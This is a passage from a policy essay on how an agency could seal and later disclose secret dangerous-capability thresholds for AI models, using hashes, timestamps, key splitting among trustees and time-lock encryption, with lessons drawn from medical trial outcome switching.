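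Timestamps are easy to get wrong. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports hashing 16 planning documents, but the dates came from the researchers' own computer, and the paper concedes that this is a record and not proof. An outside timestamp can also come too late. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) anchored its plans in the Bitcoin blockchain, but for three steps the anchor came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. An agency should therefore wait for its timestamp before it starts a test.

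Redacting a document after hashing it makes it fail the hash check. *ContextEcho* (2026) hashed 15 planning documents and then removed the author line from six of them for anonymous review. All six failed the check, although nothing of substance had changed. An agency that expects to black out names should hash them separately from the start.

The best time to set a rule is before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its thresholds and 11 test configurations on 25 March 2026 and later applied them to six models released after that date, so the thresholds could not have been fitted to those models' scores. An agency that did the same could not run private trial tests on a model before setting its rule.

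### What happened in medicine

A clinical trial's outcomes are the things it measures, such as deaths within a year. A researcher who measures 20 outcomes can report only the few that look good, a practice called outcome switching. To prevent this, leading medical journals have made trial registration a condition of publication since 2005, and many countries require registration by law.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether it worked. They examined all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, a registry entry, and compared its outcomes with those in the published report. A second researcher checked the work and a senior colleague repeated it. If a report declared a changed outcome, the team counted it as correct.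 When they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a correction letter.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Main outcomes correctly reported | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Letters the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Median delay before publication | 99 days |

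Goldacre and colleagues counted any undeclared discrepancy, however small, and did not judge whether it mattered, so 87% is not the share of trials that reached wrong conclusions. They also cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which the median study found discrepancies in main outcomes in 31% of trials, which is still a high rate for a system meant to prevent them.

All five journals were listed as endorsing the standard that requires authors to declare such changes, but the editors mostly left enforcement to others. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The New England Journal wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents, a comparison that took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. JAMA considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who run the registries.

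The public can't check verdicts against a secret threshold, so the agency's procedure has to assign someone with access to compare each verdict with the rule and tell the public whether they matched.

### An illustration with dates

This section returns to the example of the agency with 100 hacking tasks. All details of the example, including the dates, are invented. The cleared reviewer is allowed to read the agency's secrets but doesn't answer to its director.

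On 11 January 2027 the agency adopts Edition 1 of its rule. A model gets ten attempts at each task, and the rule classifies it as dangerous if it completes 40 or more tasks. The agency seals the cut-off, the procedure, the tasks and the names of officials who may grant exceptions, each with its own nonce, and publishes one combined hash. It promises to open the cut-off and procedure 30 days after it replaces the edition, and no later than 11 January 2029.

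On 8 March a developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, and the agency tests the model in an enclave, where it completes 31 tasks. On 10 March the agency logs its decision and the model goes on sale. On 14 June the agency lowers the cut-off to 30 in Edition 2, and on 14 July it discloses the old cut-off.

| Date | The public knows | The cleared reviewer knows | The developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
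| 11 January: rule sealed | A hash, its date and the latest opening date | The full rule, and that it matches the hash | What the public knows |
| 8 March: model tested | The hash of the weights, but not that a test is under way | Which model and edition the testers are using | That its model is being tested under Edition 1 |
| 10 March: decision logged | The verdict "below", with a proof that the sealed score is under the sealed cut-off | The score of 31, the cut-off of 40 and the test log | The verdict and the proof |
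| 14 June: rule amended | That Edition 2 has a new cut-off but the same tasks | That the cut-off fell from 40 to 30, and why | What the public knows |
| 14 July: old rule opened | That the cut-off was 40 from January to June, with ten attempts per task | Nothing new | That its model completed fewer than 40 tasks |

The June amendment matters most to the hospital's head of security, because the hospital may already have bought the model. A score of 31 was below the old cut-off but is above the new one. This isn't necessarily improper, since the agency may have learned that weaker models can do serious damage. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For a secret threshold, the reviewer could apply the old and new rules to past scores and publish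 how many verdicts would change.

The agency should also decide in advance how to treat models already on sale. For example, it could decide to retest any affected model within 60 days. In June it could use the same kind of proof it used for the score to show that the new cut-off was lower than the old one, without revealing either. People would then know the rule had become stricter and could ask about older models.

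### How the agency could get round it

The agency could keep its freedom to choose the verdict later by sealing a vague rule. Even careful researchers leave gaps. The first version of the preregistration for *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) left five choices open, including the smallest number of cases from which to calculate a miss rate, and a second version settled them. Before the agency seals its rule, the reviewer could have two testers apply it separately to the same old test logs. If they reach different verdicts, the wording isn't ready. For a rule that depends on expert judgement, the agency can at least specify the panel, the questions and the number of votes needed.

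Exceptions are another way to avoid applying the threshold. A draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, *ERC-8412*, offers a way to limit them. It is meant for people who pay AI agents to do work that a computer can't check by repeating it. Before the work begins, the payer registers a list of conditions and marks each as required or waivable. If the checker records that a required condition is unmet, the software rejects a verdict of "satisfied". If nobody gives a verdict by the deadline, that also counts as not satisfied.

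The agency could similarly make ten attempts per task a required condition but let a named official waive the time limit. It would log each waiver and publish the total every year. A dishonest tester could still record an unmet condition as met, so the reviewer would have to check some of the logs. A deadline also has to leave time for appeals. One commenter on the draft notes that an appeal still open at the deadline would fail automatically. Officials can also act outside the procedure, and the yearly total would not include those decisions, such as the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

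If the agency could amend its rule at any time, it could use a cut-off of 40 for one company in March and 60 for another in April, with a valid hash for each. Limiting changes to two fixed dates a year, and applying each change only to models whose hashes arrive later, would make this harder. An emergency change could require the reviewer's signature and lapse after 60 days.

The agency could also keep the rule unchanged and repeat the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck. If the agency can run the test ten times and report the lowest score, the chance of a false "below" rises to about 40%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a fixed allowance for error, with every audit using up a share once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. If an allowance of 5% is split equally over ten runs, each run can have at most a 0.5% chance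 of a false "below", which keeps the total risk at or below 5%.

The example has a latest opening date, but the agency might keep extending it. The procedure can require the agency to announce each extension publicly and give reasons, as with Project Zero's extensions. If the agency announces no extension, the procedure can allow the text to be opened, but this helps only if somebody other than the agency is able to open it.

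### Splitting the key

One answer to a refusal is to put the rule in escrow with several trustees. The agency encrypts the rule and its nonces and splits the decryption key into five shares, one for each trustee. The trustees might be a court, an inspector general, a congressional committee, a national laboratory and a university with cleared staff. Any three can rebuild the key, but any two together learn nothing about it.

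This is secret sharing, which Apple's photo-matching plan used for its threshold of 30 matches. Suppose the key is 20. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same. The agency picks two random numbers, say 13 and 7, and calculates

f(*x*) = 20 + 13*x* + 7*x*²

with arithmetic that wraps round at 101. Trustee 1 gets f(1) = 40, and the others get 74, 21, 83 and 58. Three points determine a curve of this shape, so three trustees can work back to f(0), which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 40 − 3 × 74 + 21 = −81, which wraps round to 20. With only two points, a curve exists for every possible key, and each is equally likely.

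Requiring more shares makes it harder for trustees to conspire, but it also makes a lost share more likely to block recovery. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost his. As *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) recounts, nobody could recover the result, and the association decided to vote again with a system that needs two shares out of three. Any two trustees could then conspire to recover the key. A system that needs three shares out of five tolerates two lost shares and prevents two dishonest trustees from recovering the key by themselves.

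The agency could cheat by encrypting an empty file. To catch this, the reviewer should rebuild the key from the shares once, decrypt the file, compare its contents with the January hash and then destroy the rebuilt key. The trustees also need legal authority to publish.

### Locking a file until a date

Time-lock encryption removes the need for trustees. In its classic form, the agency multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a public number *n*. Anyone who wants the key must take a given starting number, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this a set number of times. With *n* = 5 × 11 = 55 and a starting number of 2, six rounds give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the key is 16. Each round depends on the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation.

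The agency can create the puzzle quickly because it knows the primes. Squaring 2 six times in a row gives 2 to the power 64. Someone who knows 5 and 11 can divide 64 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, use the remainder, 24, as the exponent instead, and get the same answer to the puzzle. With realistic numbers, this shortcut reduces years of work to a fraction of a second.

The weakness is that the file's opening date is hard to predict. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A foreign intelligence service with faster chips could open an agency's file well before the public did, and anyone who found a way to factor *n* could open it at once.

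A newer method relies on a group of organisations that jointly publish a new digital signature every few seconds. The agency encrypts its file so that the signature due on a chosen date will unlock it. The file can be opened from exactly that date, unless the group has shut down by then or enough members conspire to sign early.

If one of the tasks still works against hospital equipment on the opening date, trustees can delay its release, while a file under either kind of time lock will open anyway. The trustees' discretion can protect people from a harmful publication, but it can also help the agency hide a mistake. The agency could therefore time-lock the old cut-off and procedure, which are unlikely to help an attacker, and leave the tasks with trustees who must publish a reason and a new date for any delay. A model's weights should not go into a time lock, because nobody can know years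 ahead what they will make possible.

### What is cheap now

Some of these steps cost almost nothing, and others are not yet practical. The estimates below are rough.

| Step | Cost today |
|---|---|
| Hash and outside timestamps | Minutes of staff time |
| Public list of editions and amendments | A few hours per change |
| Proof that a sealed score is below a sealed cut-off | Almost no computing, plus a few weeks to write and check the software |
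| Key shared among five trustees | Free software, a day's meeting and secure storage |
| Reviewer who compares verdicts with the rule | One or two salaries |
| Enclave test of a model that fits on one processor | Modest computing costs, plus legal agreements and code review |
| Enclave test of the largest models | Unknown, because the public pilots have not tried it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a long agent test | Too expensive for routine use |
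| Escrow of a leading model's weights | Cheap to store but expensive to guard |

The reviewer's salary is the largest of the costs an agency could take on now. At the slowest pace in the medical study, seven hours per comparison, reviewing 20 models a year would take 140 hours. Logs of AI agents are much longer than trial reports, so the work would take longer than that, but a small office could handle it.

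The US agencies could begin by publishing a hash of the threshold they use today. The hash would prove nothing about decisions they made in 2026 before publishing it, but they could no longer change the threshold unnoticed for the next model.
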